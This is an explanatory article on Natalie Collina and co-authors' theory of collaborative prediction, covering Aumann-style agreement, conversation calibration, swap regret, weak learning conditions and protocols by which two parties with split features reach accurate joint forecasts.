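# Collaborative prediction through agreement: the work of Natalie Collina and co-authors

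## Split information and the limits of agreement

Collaborative prediction is the problem of forecasting an outcome when the relevant facts are held by different parties who cannot easily share them. For example, a doctor notices a patient's demeanour and mood, while a predictive model receives the patient's CT scan and was trained on far more patients than any doctor will meet. The doctor cannot directly use the model's data, and nobody has a good way to encode a worried look as input to the model. Both can still estimate the probability that the patient will be back in hospital within a month, say 70 percent, and revise that estimate after seeing the other's. How much of what they know can they convey through these estimates alone?

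*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which this exchange ends in predictions as accurate as those of the best model in a chosen class that uses both parties' data. The paper's motivations include illegible data, privacy laws or contracts that forbid sharing, and data too bulky to send. It also covers cases where one team has the tools to learn from scans and the other has the tools to learn from physicians' notes, but neither can easily do both.

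As of early 2026, Natalie Collina was a fifth-year doctoral student in computer science at the University of Pennsylvania, advised by Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns. Collina studies learning and strategic interaction between people and AI systems, and when that interaction leads to cooperation, alignment or collusion. *Collaborative Prediction* came out in April 2025 and had spotlight talks at two workshops that year. Its conference version is part of the 2026 ACM-SIAM Symposium on Discrete Algorithms (SODA), and the website of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 also lists the paper.

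### The basic terms

Features are the facts about a case that a party can see, here the scan for one and the demeanour for the other. The two parties are usually called Alice and Bob. The outcome is a number y between 0 and 1, often 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. Squared error is (prediction − y)², so a prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if the patient returns and 0.49 if not. A prediction of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 in both cases.

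A common prior is a probability distribution over cases that both parties know and share before seeing any evidence, such as how often each combination of scan, demeanour and readmission occurs in the population. Calibration is a much weaker requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases with a forecast of v, the average outcome is v. For example, if a hundred patients have a forecast of 0.7, seventy are readmitted. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives every patient the hospital's overall readmission rate is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish between patients.

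External regret is the total squared error of a run of predictions minus that of the single model, from a given class, that would have done best on the same cases in hindsight. If the forecasts for a hundred patients have a total squared error of 18 and the best linear formula would have had 15, the external regret is 3. A joint class is one whose models may use Alice's features and Bob's together. Information aggregation means reaching predictions as good as pooled features would allow, and Collina and colleagues count it as achieved when the final predictions have no external regret against the joint class.

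### How Bayesians come to agree

The theory starts from Aumann's four-page paper *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which considers two people who share a prior but have seen different evidence. Each updates on their private evidence to form a posterior probability for some event. Aumann proved that if the two posteriors are common knowledge, they are equal. Common knowledge requires that both people know the two posteriors, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows that, and so on without end.

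To prove this, let P be the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob. P divides into pieces according to what Alice might have seen. Her posterior must be the same number p on every piece, since otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is an average over those pieces, so it is also p. The same argument applied to what Bob might have seen shows that this probability equals his posterior q, so p = q.

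Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as a small example from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely states, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Alice knows only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob knows only whether it is 4. Suppose the true state is 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2, Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1. The two posteriors are therefore not both common knowledge, so they can differ.

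Suppose Alice and Bob now share their predictions. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. If the state were 3, Alice would now predict 0. She predicts 1/2, so Bob rules out state 3 as well and changes his prediction to 1/2. This kind of conversation, in which the parties take turns stating and revising predictions until their predictions are close, is called an agreement protocol. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that with finitely many possible states, such a conversation always ends in agreement after finitely many rounds, though their bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of states.

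*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) showed that the length of the conversation need not depend on how much Alice and Bob know. Aaronson had expected the conversation to be very long, which might have explained why honest, rational people go on disagreeing. If Alice and Bob only need to come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ over cases from their prior, then on the order of 1/(ε²δ) messages of two bits each suffice. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2,000 messages, before constants. This is a worst-case upper bound, and most conversations may be far shorter, but Aaronson also built examples in which the standard exchange of posteriors uses nearly 1/ε² bits.

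### Agreement that leaves information unused

Sometimes the exchange does pool all the information. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each privately tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other gets tails and says 1/3. Each can infer the other's toss from the estimate, so both move to 1/2, as they would have if they had shared the tosses directly. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, the estimates will still converge, but they no longer identify the evidence, because three heads in four tosses also produces 2/3.

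In the worst case, the predictions that two parties exchange carry none of their information. Collina and colleagues give an example with two fair, independent random bits. Alice sees one and Bob sees the other, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Whichever bit Alice sees, Bob's is equally likely to match it, so she predicts 1/2. Because she would have predicted 1/2 with the other bit too, Bob learns nothing from her prediction and also predicts 1/2, so they agree immediately. Their squared error is 1/4 in every case, but it would have been 0 if they had shown each other their bits.

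Both parties here are perfect Bayesians with the right prior, and both are calibrated. Further rounds would not help, since neither has any reason to change their estimate. Researchers have known since Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis that parties can agree without aggregating their information. Agreement in Aaronson's sense does not guarantee aggregation either, because his paper studies how long the agents take to agree and does not address whether their shared estimate matches reality. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) listed two questions as open after Aaronson: when the parties can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computation, and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

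### Calibration in place of Bayesian reasoning

The computational question matters because the classical theorems assume that the parties can do a great deal of computation. If a state of the world takes 10,000 bits to describe, a Bayesian needs a prior over 2 to the power 10,000 states and must update it after each message. Aaronson showed how agents could imitate the exchange by random sampling, but the number of sampling steps is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). The theorems also assume behaviour unlike that of people. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent and Alice answers 90 percent, a Bayesian Alice must expect Bob's next estimate to be, on average, 90 percent.

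*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), drops the assumptions of a common prior and Bayesian updating. In its setting, a doctor and a model face a long series of cases, one a day. The model gives a prediction, the doctor answers with another, and they alternate until two successive predictions are within ε of each other. Both then learn the outcome before the next case. An adversary may choose the cases, so they need not come from any probability distribution.

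They replace Bayesian reasoning with a condition they call conversation calibration. It requires that, for every round k and every pair of values v and v′, the average outcome is v among the days on which the doctor said v′ in round k − 1 and the model answered v in round k. For example, if there are 200 days on which the doctor said 0.4 and the model then answered 0.7, 140 of those patients should return to hospital. The doctor must satisfy the same condition with the roles reversed. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be unbiased given the whole conversation so far, whereas conversation calibration requires a party to be unbiased only given its current number and the other party's last one. That leaves few enough combinations for an algorithm to track, particularly since the formal version groups the other party's numbers into ranges and tolerates small errors.

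Agreement is fast because each round of disagreement lowers the squared error. On the 200 days just described, the average outcome is 0.7, so predicting 0.7 instead of 0.4 lowers the average squared error by 0.3² = 0.09. In general, when a calibrated party answers with a number at least ε away from the last one, the answer lowers the average error on those days by at least ε². If the parties still disagree on a fraction δ of all days after a given round, that round lowered the average error over all days by at least ε²δ. Average squared error lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. With an allowance for imperfect calibration, Collina and colleagues get agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, which is Aaronson's bound up to a constant.

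The same accounting shows that conversation reduces prediction error. For any round that at least a fraction δ of conversations reach, the average error is lower than that of either party's opening predictions by at least roughly ε²δ for each round so far. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.0005 per round, though the actual reduction may be larger.

Collina and colleagues also give a procedure that makes any existing model conversation-calibrated, whatever the other party does. The opening message is the model's own prediction. For each later round, the procedure keeps a separate calibration algorithm for each range the doctor's last prediction could fall in, and the matching algorithm chooses the reply from its record of past outcomes. These later replies therefore make no further use of the scan. The guarantee requires a record on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days,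 which is eight billion cases for the same ε and δ, before constants. The procedure covers only the model, so the doctor must still be assumed to be conversation-calibrated, though this is a far weaker assumption than perfect rationality.

The method stretches in several directions:

- If the outcome has d components instead of one, such as the probabilities of d diagnoses, the bound becomes 2d/(ε²δ) rounds.
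- The parties can exchange recommended actions, such as a treatment or a test, instead of numbers. They agree when each rates the other's recommendation within ε of the best available action. This takes at most 1/(εδ) + 1 rounds regardless of d, or 201 for the values above. The bound is better because the accounting now runs on the doctor's utility, and a disagreement of ε is worth ε there instead of ε².
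- With n parties the total is at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. One party has to be conversation-calibrated towards each of the others, and the others only towards that one.
- Perfect Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy the condition automatically, in the long run and up to vanishing error. If the cases are independent draws from a shared prior, every day is statistically alike, so a bound that holds on most days also holds for a single conversation with high probability. That recovers Aaronson's theorem.

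Collina and colleagues conclude that the agreement theorems needed only tractable calibration from Bayesian rationality. That seems right for agreement, but the old limitation remains. Alice and Bob with their two bits are perfectly conversation-calibrated, because half of the outcomes are 1 on the days when both say 1/2. They agree in the second round, but their error stays at 1/4.

The 2025 paper states outright that its predecessor "says nothing about information aggregation". In an August 2025 talk, *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Goel (2025) presented the two papers as successive steps, from fast agreement to aggregation. In the second step, the parties still exchange only predictions, but each must now compete with the best models on its own features as well as be calibrated. This step also depends on a weak learning condition, which relates what models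 using one party's features can achieve to what joint models can achieve.

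## When agreement is enough: the condition and a worked example

Alice and Bob can agree without using any of their information, as the example with two bits shows. In other cases, exchanging predictions recovers all of the information, even when one party's share looks worthless by itself. Suppose Bob has a noisy measurement of what they want to predict, and Alice knows only the noise. Let the signal s and the noise n each be +1/2 or −1/2, independently and with equal probability. The outcome is y = 1/2 + s, which is either 0 or 1. Alice sees n, and Bob sees the sum n + s.

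Alice's number is independent of the outcome, so her best prediction alone is always 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. Bob knows the outcome when his number is 1 or −1. When it is 0, which happens half the time, the noise has cancelled the signal and his best prediction is 1/2. His average squared error is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. With both numbers the error is 0, because y = 1/2 + (n + s) − n.

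No formula for combining Alice's and Bob's best predictions can replace the conversation here. Alice's best prediction is always 1/2, so it adds no information to Bob's, and any such formula has an error of at least 1/8. *Collaborative Prediction* uses the same construction on a different scale to prove that interaction can be necessary even when all the best predictors are linear.

If Bob speaks first and Alice replies, the error falls to 0:

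| n (Alice sees) | s | n + s (Bob sees) | Outcome | Bob says | Alice replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1/2 | +1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| −1/2 | +1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Bob says 0 or 1, Alice repeats it. When he says 1/2, she knows that n + s = 0, so s = −n and the outcome is 1/2 − n. She can now work out the outcome from her own number, which did not help her predict it before Bob spoke.

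### Why external regret is too weak

Collina and colleagues describe when this works in general by comparing the joint class with two smaller classes of models, one that uses only Alice's features and one that uses only Bob's. In the example, each party's models are the linear formulas a × (own number) + b, with a between −1 and 1, and a joint model is the sum of one model from each party.

Success is measured against the best model in the joint class, which may be less accurate than the best possible predictor using all the features. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob each see a fair, independent bit, 0 or 1, and the outcome is the product of the two. The best joint linear model is half the sum of the bits minus 1/4, and its error is 1/16. Multiplying the bits would give an error of 0, but a conversation that ended with an error of 1/16 would still count as a full success because no joint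 linear model does better.

Predictions can have no external regret against either party's class and still have a higher error than the best joint model. In the signal-and-noise example, Bob's opening predictions have an error of 1/8. This equals the error of the best model in Bob's class and is lower than the 1/4 of the best model in Alice's, but the best joint model has an error of 0. In the example with the product of two bits, always predicting half of Alice's bit also gives an error of 1/8. No linear model of either party has a lower error, but the best joint linear model has an error of 1/16.

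Swap regret is a finer comparison that can use a different model for each predicted value. For all the cases that received the same prediction, it measures how much lower the error of the best model for just those cases is, and it adds up these differences over all the predicted values. When Bob predicts 1/2, his average error is 1/4, whereas Alice's model 1/2 − n makes no error. This happens in half of the cases, so Bob's average swap regret against Alice's class is 1/8, which here is the whole gap between his error and that of the best joint model. External regret does not capture this gap because 1/2 − n is a bad model overall. Its average error across all the cases is 1/2, twice that of always predicting 1/2.

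Predictions without swap regret are also calibrated if the classes include constant models. If outcomes averaged 0.6 in the cases where the prediction was 0.7, the constant model that always predicts 0.6 would do better in those cases.

Suppose Alice's predictions have no swap regret against her class, and Bob's have none against his. If they agree on every case, they make the same sequence of predictions, so that sequence has no swap regret against either class.

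### The weak learning condition

Even that does not rule out a better joint model, as the example of the two differing bits shows. To rule one out, Collina and colleagues add the weak learning condition. It requires that, for any probability distribution over cases and any γ between 0 and 1, if the best joint model has an error at least γ below that of the best constant guess, then some model of Alice's or Bob's has an error at least w(γ) below that of the same constant guess. The margin function w must be continuous, strictly increasing and convex, with w(γ) never greater than γ.

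The condition is weak because w(γ) may be far smaller than γ. It is still demanding because it must hold for every distribution, including the distribution of only those cases with a particular prediction. Over all the cases in the signal-and-noise example, the joint model improves on the best constant guess by 1/4, and Bob's best model improves on it by 1/8. In the cases where Bob predicts 1/2, his number is always 0, so his models gain nothing, but Alice's best model gains the full 1/4. The condition requires only one party to have a useful model on each distribution, and that party can differ from one distribution to another.

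The idea comes from boosting, a family of methods that combine models only slightly better than a trivial guess into an accurate predictor. Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, gave a simple version for a single learner. Their algorithm groups the cases by current prediction, fits a new model to each group, and repeats until the error stops falling noticeably. They also showed that predictions that no model in the class can improve within any group are guaranteed to be the best possible if and only if the class satisfies a weak learning condition. Their condition has the same margin γ on both sides. Collina and colleagues extend it to two parties and allow the second margin to be smaller.

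Under this condition, predictions that have no swap regret against either party's class also have no external regret against the joint class. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that some joint model has a lower total error than the predictions.

1. Group the cases by predicted value. The joint model does better in total, so it does better on at least one group, say the cases with prediction v.
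2. The predictions are calibrated, so v is the average outcome in that group. It is therefore also the best constant guess there.
3. The joint model beats the best constant guess on this group. By the weak learning condition, some model of Alice's or Bob's does too.
4. That model has a lower error than the predictions on the cases where they equal v. The predictions therefore have swap regret, which contradicts the assumption.

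When small errors are allowed, the result becomes a bound. If the average swap regret per case is at most r, the average error is at most 2w⁻¹(r) above that of the best joint model, where w⁻¹(r) is the joint gain for which the condition guarantees a one-party gain of r. Half of the bound covers predictions that are only roughly calibrated, and the other half covers the gains that one-party models could still make. Because w is convex, the proof can average over groups with different gains. If the predictions don't have low swap regret themselves but differ on average by q from a sequence that does, the bound rises by at most 3q. This matters because Alice and Bob usually agree only approximately.

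### Sums of bounded models

Collina and colleagues prove that the condition holds whenever the joint models are sums of one function per party, these functions never exceed some bound C ≥ 1/2 in absolute value, and each party's class still contains its functions after they are scaled down or shifted by a constant. The margin function is then w(γ) = γ²/(16C²). Linear models with bounded coefficients on bounded features meet these requirements. The result needs no assumption about how the data are generated.

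The proof is short. Let μ be the average outcome, which is the best constant guess, and write E for an average over cases. Write the joint model as μ + h. Its gain over the constant guess is

2E[h(y − μ)] − E[h²].

If this is at least γ, then E[h(y − μ)] is at least γ/2, because E[h²] can't be negative. Now h is the sum of a function f_A of Alice's features, a function f_B of Bob's, and a constant. The constant contributes nothing, because y − μ averages to 0. So at least one of the two functions, say f_A, has E[f_A(y − μ)] of at least γ/4. Let Alice predict μ + αf_A for some small α. By the same formula, her gain is at least

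αγ/2 − α²C².

Choosing α = γ/(4C²) makes this γ²/(16C²).

Alice takes only a small step in the direction of f_A because f_A may be mostly noise that f_B would have cancelled. The small step makes the guarantee loose in easy cases. In the signal-and-noise example, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the theorem guarantees a one-party gain of 1/256, while Bob's actual gain is 1/8, which is 32 times as large. The square also weakens the boosting bound, which becomes 8√r when C = 1. Guaranteeing an error within 0.1 of the best joint model therefore requires an average swap regret r of at most 1/6400.

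Could a better proof avoid the bound C or the square? Collina and colleagues show that it could not, by making Bob's signal fainter. Let Bob see n + s/ρ instead of n + s, for some ρ of at least 1. If coefficients can be as large as we like, the joint model 1/2 + ρ × (Bob's number − Alice's number) is still exact and still gains 1/4. Alice's models still gain nothing, and Bob's best linear model gains only 1/(4(ρ² + 1)). That is 1/8 for ρ = 1, about 0.0025 for ρ = 10, and as close to 0 as we like for larger ρ. No margin function can therefore promise a fixed positive gain when γ = 1/4. (For ρ above 1, Bob could actually read s off his number with a nonlinear rule, since n + s/ρ then takes four different values. His class doesn't contain such a rule.)

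If the coefficients are capped at 1 again, the best joint model can no longer fully scale up the faint signal, and its gain drops to about 1/(2ρ). Bob's gain is still about 1/(4ρ²), the square of the joint gain. When ρ goes from 10 to 100, the joint gain falls roughly tenfold, from 0.0475 to 0.0050, while Bob's falls a hundredfold. So for bounded linear models, the square cannot be removed, and only the constant in front of it could improve.

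### Where the condition fails

The example of the two differing bits violates the condition if joint models may multiply the parties' features. A joint model can then predict perfectly, but neither party's models improve on the constant guess of 1/2. If joint models may only add features, the best of them also predicts 1/2 every time, so the prediction Alice and Bob agree on already meets the standard. This restriction lowers the standard to one the parties can meet, but it does not recover the lost information.

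Collina and colleagues also show that their argument needs the condition. When the condition fails, they take a distribution on which a joint model beats the best constant guess but neither party's models do. Always predicting that constant then produces no swap regret against either party, even though the joint model is better. With the unbounded linear models above, Bob's gain never reaches 0, but the conclusion is nearly the same. For ρ = 10, always predicting 1/2 has a swap regret of only about 0.0025 but an external regret of 1/4.

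This rules out a weaker condition only for the approach based on swap regret. Other protocols may not need weak learning. For example, two parties with one bit each could send each other their bits, and *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) gives protocols that succeed under a weaker assumption.

### Comparison with information substitutes

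*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives an earlier condition for perfect Bayesians with a common prior. It assumes that the parties' information consists of substitutes, meaning that one party's information reduces expected squared error less for someone who already has the other's. This must hold at the start and also after any narrowing of what Alice might have seen and what Bob might have seen, because a conversation narrows both.

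Under this assumption, agreement implies accuracy whatever protocol the parties used to reach it. If the average squared difference between their estimates is at most 4ε, then each estimate has an average squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the one they would form by sharing everything. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* includes this result as an answer to when an agreed estimate is approximately correct. Because of the cube root, the guarantee requires very close agreement. To ensure an average squared distance of at most 0.01, ε must be one billionth, so the estimates can typically differ by only about 0.00006.

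The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, Bob can usually tell which interval Alice's estimate lies in, so hearing the interval would teach him little. Someone who knows only the interval would gain almost nothing from the rest of Alice's information, because it can move the estimate only within that interval. If the parties' information consists of substitutes, Bob would gain no more from it than that person would. His estimate is therefore already close to the one he would make with all of Alice's information.

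The signal-and-noise example violates this assumption. Learning n is worth nothing to someone without Bob's number but 1/8 to Bob. The conversation succeeds anyway, so the substitutes assumption is sufficient for aggregation but not necessary.

Frongillo and colleagues use substitutes to show that parties who come close to agreement stay fairly close from then on. The example also lacks this useful property. Suppose Alice speaks first. She says 1/2, and if Bob's number is 0, he says 1/2 as well. If they stopped at this first agreement, they would miss Alice's next prediction, which is 0 or 1 and is correct.

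Collina and colleagues adapt the substitutes condition to classes of models and show that it implies weak learning with w(γ) = γ/2. The joint model's gain over the constant guess equals Alice's best gain plus what the joint model adds to hers. Under substitutes, the added part is at most Bob's best gain. If the joint model gains at least γ, Alice's and Bob's best gains therefore sum to at least γ, so one of them is at least γ/2. The converse is false, because bounded linear models satisfy weak learning but only with a margin proportional to γ², which is too small for the substitutes condition to hold.

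Collina and colleagues use a weaker condition than Frongillo and colleagues and reach a weaker conclusion. Frongillo and colleagues restrict the prior and get estimates close to the best possible given all the information. Collina and colleagues allow any distribution when the joint models are bounded sums, but guarantee only the accuracy of the best such sum. When the target is the product of two bits, the bits are not substitutes, so Frongillo and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Collina and colleagues' theorem guarantees an error of about 1/16 or less after a long enough conversation. Two Bayesians would reach an error of 0 in two rounds, because Alice's first prediction, either 0 or 1/2, reveals her bit.

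## Learning algorithms as the two parties

Alice and Bob match the joint class, by the boosting theorem, if they produce one sequence of predictions with low swap regret against both of their classes. This is hard because neither can check the other's models. Collina and colleagues show how ordinary learning algorithms can do it in three settings: daily forecasts, training on a fixed data set, and choosing actions when outcomes have many dimensions.

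### Daily forecasts

The online protocol runs for T days, with K rounds of conversation a day. Each day, Alice and Bob each see their own features of a new case. Alice predicts in odd rounds and Bob in even rounds. Each can use their own features, the conversation so far and the record of earlier days. The prediction in round K is final, and both parties then learn the outcome. An adversary may choose each case after seeing everything that happened before.

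Both parties must have low conversation swap regret. For Alice, this means low swap regret against her own class of models in each of her rounds, measured separately for each range of Bob's previous prediction. For example, she has conversation swap regret if one of her models would have predicted the outcomes better than she did on the days when Bob said between 0.40 and 0.41 in round 4 and she answered 0.7 in round 5. When her class includes the constant models, low conversation swap regret also makes her approximately conversation-calibrated.

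As with conversation calibration, conditioning only on Bob's last prediction keeps the number of groups manageable. With ten possible predictions and nine earlier rounds, conditioning on the whole conversation would mean tracking a billion possibilities. *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, a conference tutorial (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026), also considers conditioning only on Alice's own prediction, which is easy but doesn't make her learn anything from Bob.

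Alice can start from any online learning algorithm with low external regret against her class. A 2024 method by Garg and colleagues converts it into one with low swap regret. She then runs a separate copy for each combination of her round and the range containing Bob's last prediction. If Bob says 0.4 in round 4, she uses the copy for round 5 and the range containing 0.4, and she later updates that copy with the day's outcome. Bob does the same with the roles reversed.

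Each copy takes Alice's features as input. This is the main difference from the 2024 agreement procedure, in which the later replies used only past outcomes. In the signal-and-noise example, the copy Alice uses in round 3 when Bob predicts 1/2 learns the model 1/2 − n, and the copies she uses when he predicts 0 or 1 learn to repeat his prediction.

Because each copy solves an ordinary learning problem, the protocol is computationally efficient whenever each party can learn efficiently on its own features. The running time of Bedaywi and colleagues' protocols depends instead on the number of possible observations and actions.

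### Why the last prediction is good enough

The proof first finds a round in which the new prediction is close to the previous one on most days. As in the 2024 paper, every round with many large gaps lowers the average squared error. Calibrated predictions have an average error of at most 1/4 to begin with, so this can't happen often. In at least one round, the fraction of days with a gap of ε or more is therefore at most

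1/(2Kε²) + β/(2ε²),

where β combines the parties' learning errors with the widths of their ranges. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 5 percent. For the second term to add no more than another 5 percent, β must be at most 0.001. Even if the learners made no errors, each party would then need about 2,000 ranges, and so about a million copies of its algorithm.

Suppose this near-agreement is between Alice's predictions in round 5 and Bob's in round 6. Alice's algorithm ensures that her predictions have low swap regret against her own class. Bob's algorithm ensures that, within each range of her predictions, none of his models does much better than his replies. Since his replies are close to her predictions on most days, none of his models does much better than her predictions either. Her predictions therefore have low swap regret against both classes, after a small adjustment to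 account for Bob's guarantee applying to ranges of her predictions and not to exact values. On average, the adjustment moves a prediction by at most half the combined width of the two parties' ranges.

The boosting theorem now applies to round 5, but Alice and Bob don't know in advance which round it will apply to. They can still use the last round, because each later answer is nearly calibrated and so can raise the average error only slightly. External regret depends only on the total error, so the final predictions have low external regret against the joint class, though they may not have low swap regret. The increases in error can add up over many rounds, so K must not grow too fast relative to T.

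This argument works only if the parties keep talking after they agree. In the 2024 protocol, conversations stop at agreement, which may come in round 2 on one day and round 7 on another. The final predictions therefore come from different rounds, and together they can have high swap regret even if the predictions in each round have low swap regret.

In the signal-and-noise example, stopping at the first agreement would leave an average error of 1/8. If the parties always continue to round 3, the error is 0 once the algorithms have learned.

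### How slow the guarantee is

The average regret against the joint class goes to 0 for any bounded classes that satisfy the weak learning condition and that standard online algorithms can learn. K has to grow with T, but slowly.

For linear models with bounded coefficients, Collina and colleagues set K = T^(3/28) and show that total regret grows at most as T^(55/56), ignoring logarithms and factors for the number of features and the size of the coefficients. The bound on average regret per day therefore shrinks as T^(−1/56), so halving it takes about 2^56, or 72 quadrillion, times as many days. Actual regret may fall faster, but the paper reports no experiments. Collina and colleagues suggest testing the protocols on tasks that combine data types, such as images and text.

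Each party starts from an algorithm by Azoury and Warmuth, whose total regret over T days is at most 2d ln(T + 1) + 1 with d features and coefficients of norm at most 1. With ten features and a million days, that is about 277, or 0.0003 per day, so learning linear models is not what makes the bound shrink so slowly.

Most of the loss comes from the later steps. Even if the learners made no errors, the proof would bound the average swap regret in the round with near-agreement only by 8 × (1/(2K))^(1/3). For K = 1,000 this is 0.63, which is useless because calibrated predictions never have average swap regret above 1/4. When C = 1, an error within 0.1 of the best joint model's requires a swap regret of 1/6400. By this formula, that takes about 67 trillion rounds a day, whereas the signal-and-noise example takes three.

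### Training on a fixed data set

If the cases are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the parties can train their models once and then use them on new cases. Both know the outcomes of the same n training cases, but each sees only their own features. They exchange predictions rounded to multiples of 1/m, and training works as follows:

1. Bob fits a model to his features and sends Alice its prediction for every training case.
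2. Alice groups the cases by Bob's prediction. Within each group, she runs the boosting algorithm of Globus-Harris and colleagues on her own features, which refits her model until the error falls by less than 1/m².
3. She keeps the new model for a group only if its error is more than 1/m² below the error of Bob's prediction. Otherwise she repeats his prediction.
4. She sends her predictions to Bob, who does the same with groups based on hers. They continue to take turns until nobody changes a prediction.

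In the signal-and-noise example, Bob's first model is 1/2 + (n + s)/2. Alice improves on it only in the group where he predicts 1/2. Her new predictions are exact, so Bob finds nothing to improve and training ends.

The two parties must converse again for each new case, using the models they saved, because training doesn't produce a single model that either could run alone. Bob gives his first prediction, and Alice looks up the model she trained for that round and prediction and applies it to her features. They continue this way through all the rounds from training.

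The analysis is simpler than for daily forecasts because the parties eventually agree exactly on every case. Collina and colleagues prove that training stops after at most m² rounds and that the final predictions have average swap regret of at most 3/m against both classes. The boosting theorem then implies that the error of these predictions on the training data exceeds that of the best joint model by at most 2w⁻¹(3/m).

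For sums of bounded models with C = 1, this excess is 8√(3/m). Reducing it to 0.1 requires m = 19,200, which allows up to about 370 million rounds. For m below about 3,000, the bound is above 1/4, while always predicting 1/2 already guarantees an excess of at most 1/4.

The result carries over to new cases if the training set is large enough. The required size grows as m⁷ times a logarithm and a measure of the joint class's complexity. For m = 19,200, m⁷ alone is about 10³⁰. As with daily forecasts, these are worst-case bounds. The example above takes only two rounds after Bob's first model, and the second round changes nothing.

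### Sending actions instead of predictions

A doctor may care about many outcomes at once, such as whether a patient will have sepsis, a fast heart rate or low blood pressure in each of the next 24 hours. Predicting the risk of each outcome in each hour takes 72 numbers. If each number is a multiple of 0.1, there are about 10⁷⁵ possible predictions, and no algorithm can check calibration separately for each one.

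In this setting, Alice and Bob still predict the outcomes, but each sends only the action that is best given their own current prediction, according to a utility function they both know. If the options are antibiotics, surgery and no treatment, there are only three possible messages.

Decision calibration replaces calibration of the full prediction. For each action, it requires the average prediction to equal the average outcome in every dimension, across all the cases where that action is best according to the prediction. Suppose antibiotics look best for 200 patients, whose predicted risk of sepsis averages 30 percent. Then 60 of them should develop sepsis, and the other predicted outcomes should be right on average too.

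Collina and colleagues assume that utility is linear in the outcome, just as expected utility is linear in the probabilities of different outcomes. The predictions then give the correct average utility of each action for these 200 patients. Antibiotics had the highest predicted utility for each patient, so giving all of them surgery instead would not have raised their average utility.

A policy, meaning a rule that maps features to actions, might still do better by treating some of these patients differently. For example, it might choose surgery for those with a certain scan result. Decision cross-calibration rules this out for every policy in a chosen class. It requires the predictions to be right on average for each combination of the action with the highest predicted utility and the action the policy would choose. The predictions then also give the correct average utility of following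 the policy. Since the policy's action never has a higher predicted utility than the best action under the predictions, the policy can't do better on average.

In a conversation, both conditions must hold separately for each action the other party might just have sent. A party therefore runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each combination of one of its rounds and a previous action. The proof of fast agreement needs decision calibration, which low swap regret for actions doesn't imply.

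The guarantee has the same form as before. If the policy classes satisfy a weak learning condition stated in terms of utility, the average utility of the final actions approaches or exceeds that of the best joint policy. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of outcome dimensions and the cube of the number of actions. The paper doesn't identify any policy classes that satisfy this condition, whereas for predictions it identifies sums of bounded models, so it is less clear where the result for actions applies.

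### Comparison with vertically federated learning

Vertically federated learning also deals with features split between parties. It aims to train a model as if the parties had pooled their data, without showing anyone the raw data. The standard methods train on all the features under encryption. For example, one method for logistic regression uses encryption that lets computers add numbers without decrypting them.

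These methods directly imitate training on pooled data, so they don't need a weak learning condition. But the parties must train one model together, and encryption adds computation. In the protocols of Collina and colleagues, each party trains only on its own data with its own tools, and message length doesn't depend on the number of features.

However, sending only predictions can still reveal the features. In the signal-and-noise example, Bob predicts 0, 1/2 or 1, and Alice can infer from his prediction exactly which number he saw.

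### More parties and faster rates

*Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) extends the problem to many parties. Predictions flow in one direction through a network of agents. Each agent sees some of the features and the predictions of the agents just before it, fits a model that uses both as inputs, and passes on its own prediction. Alice and Bob instead use earlier predictions to sort cases into groups. The data come from a fixed distribution, and the agents' predictions are compared with those of the best linear model on all the features.

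Kearns, Roth and Ryu analyzed a line of D agents in which any M consecutive agents together see all the features. They proved that the last agent's error exceeds that of the best linear model by at most an amount proportional to M/√D. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, improved this to M²/D, so halving the bound takes twice as many agents instead of four times as many. They also showed that, for M of at least 8, no better rate is possible in general.

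Both proofs divide the line into blocks of M agents and use the fact that the error never rises along the line. The error can fall by only a limited total amount, so in some block it falls very little. Each feature is visible to some agent in that block, so a small drop means that no feature could have helped much and the error is already near the best possible. The original proof allowed for the largest possible total drop. Bateni and colleagues apply the argument again to the second half of the line, where the error is already low and the total drop must be smaller.

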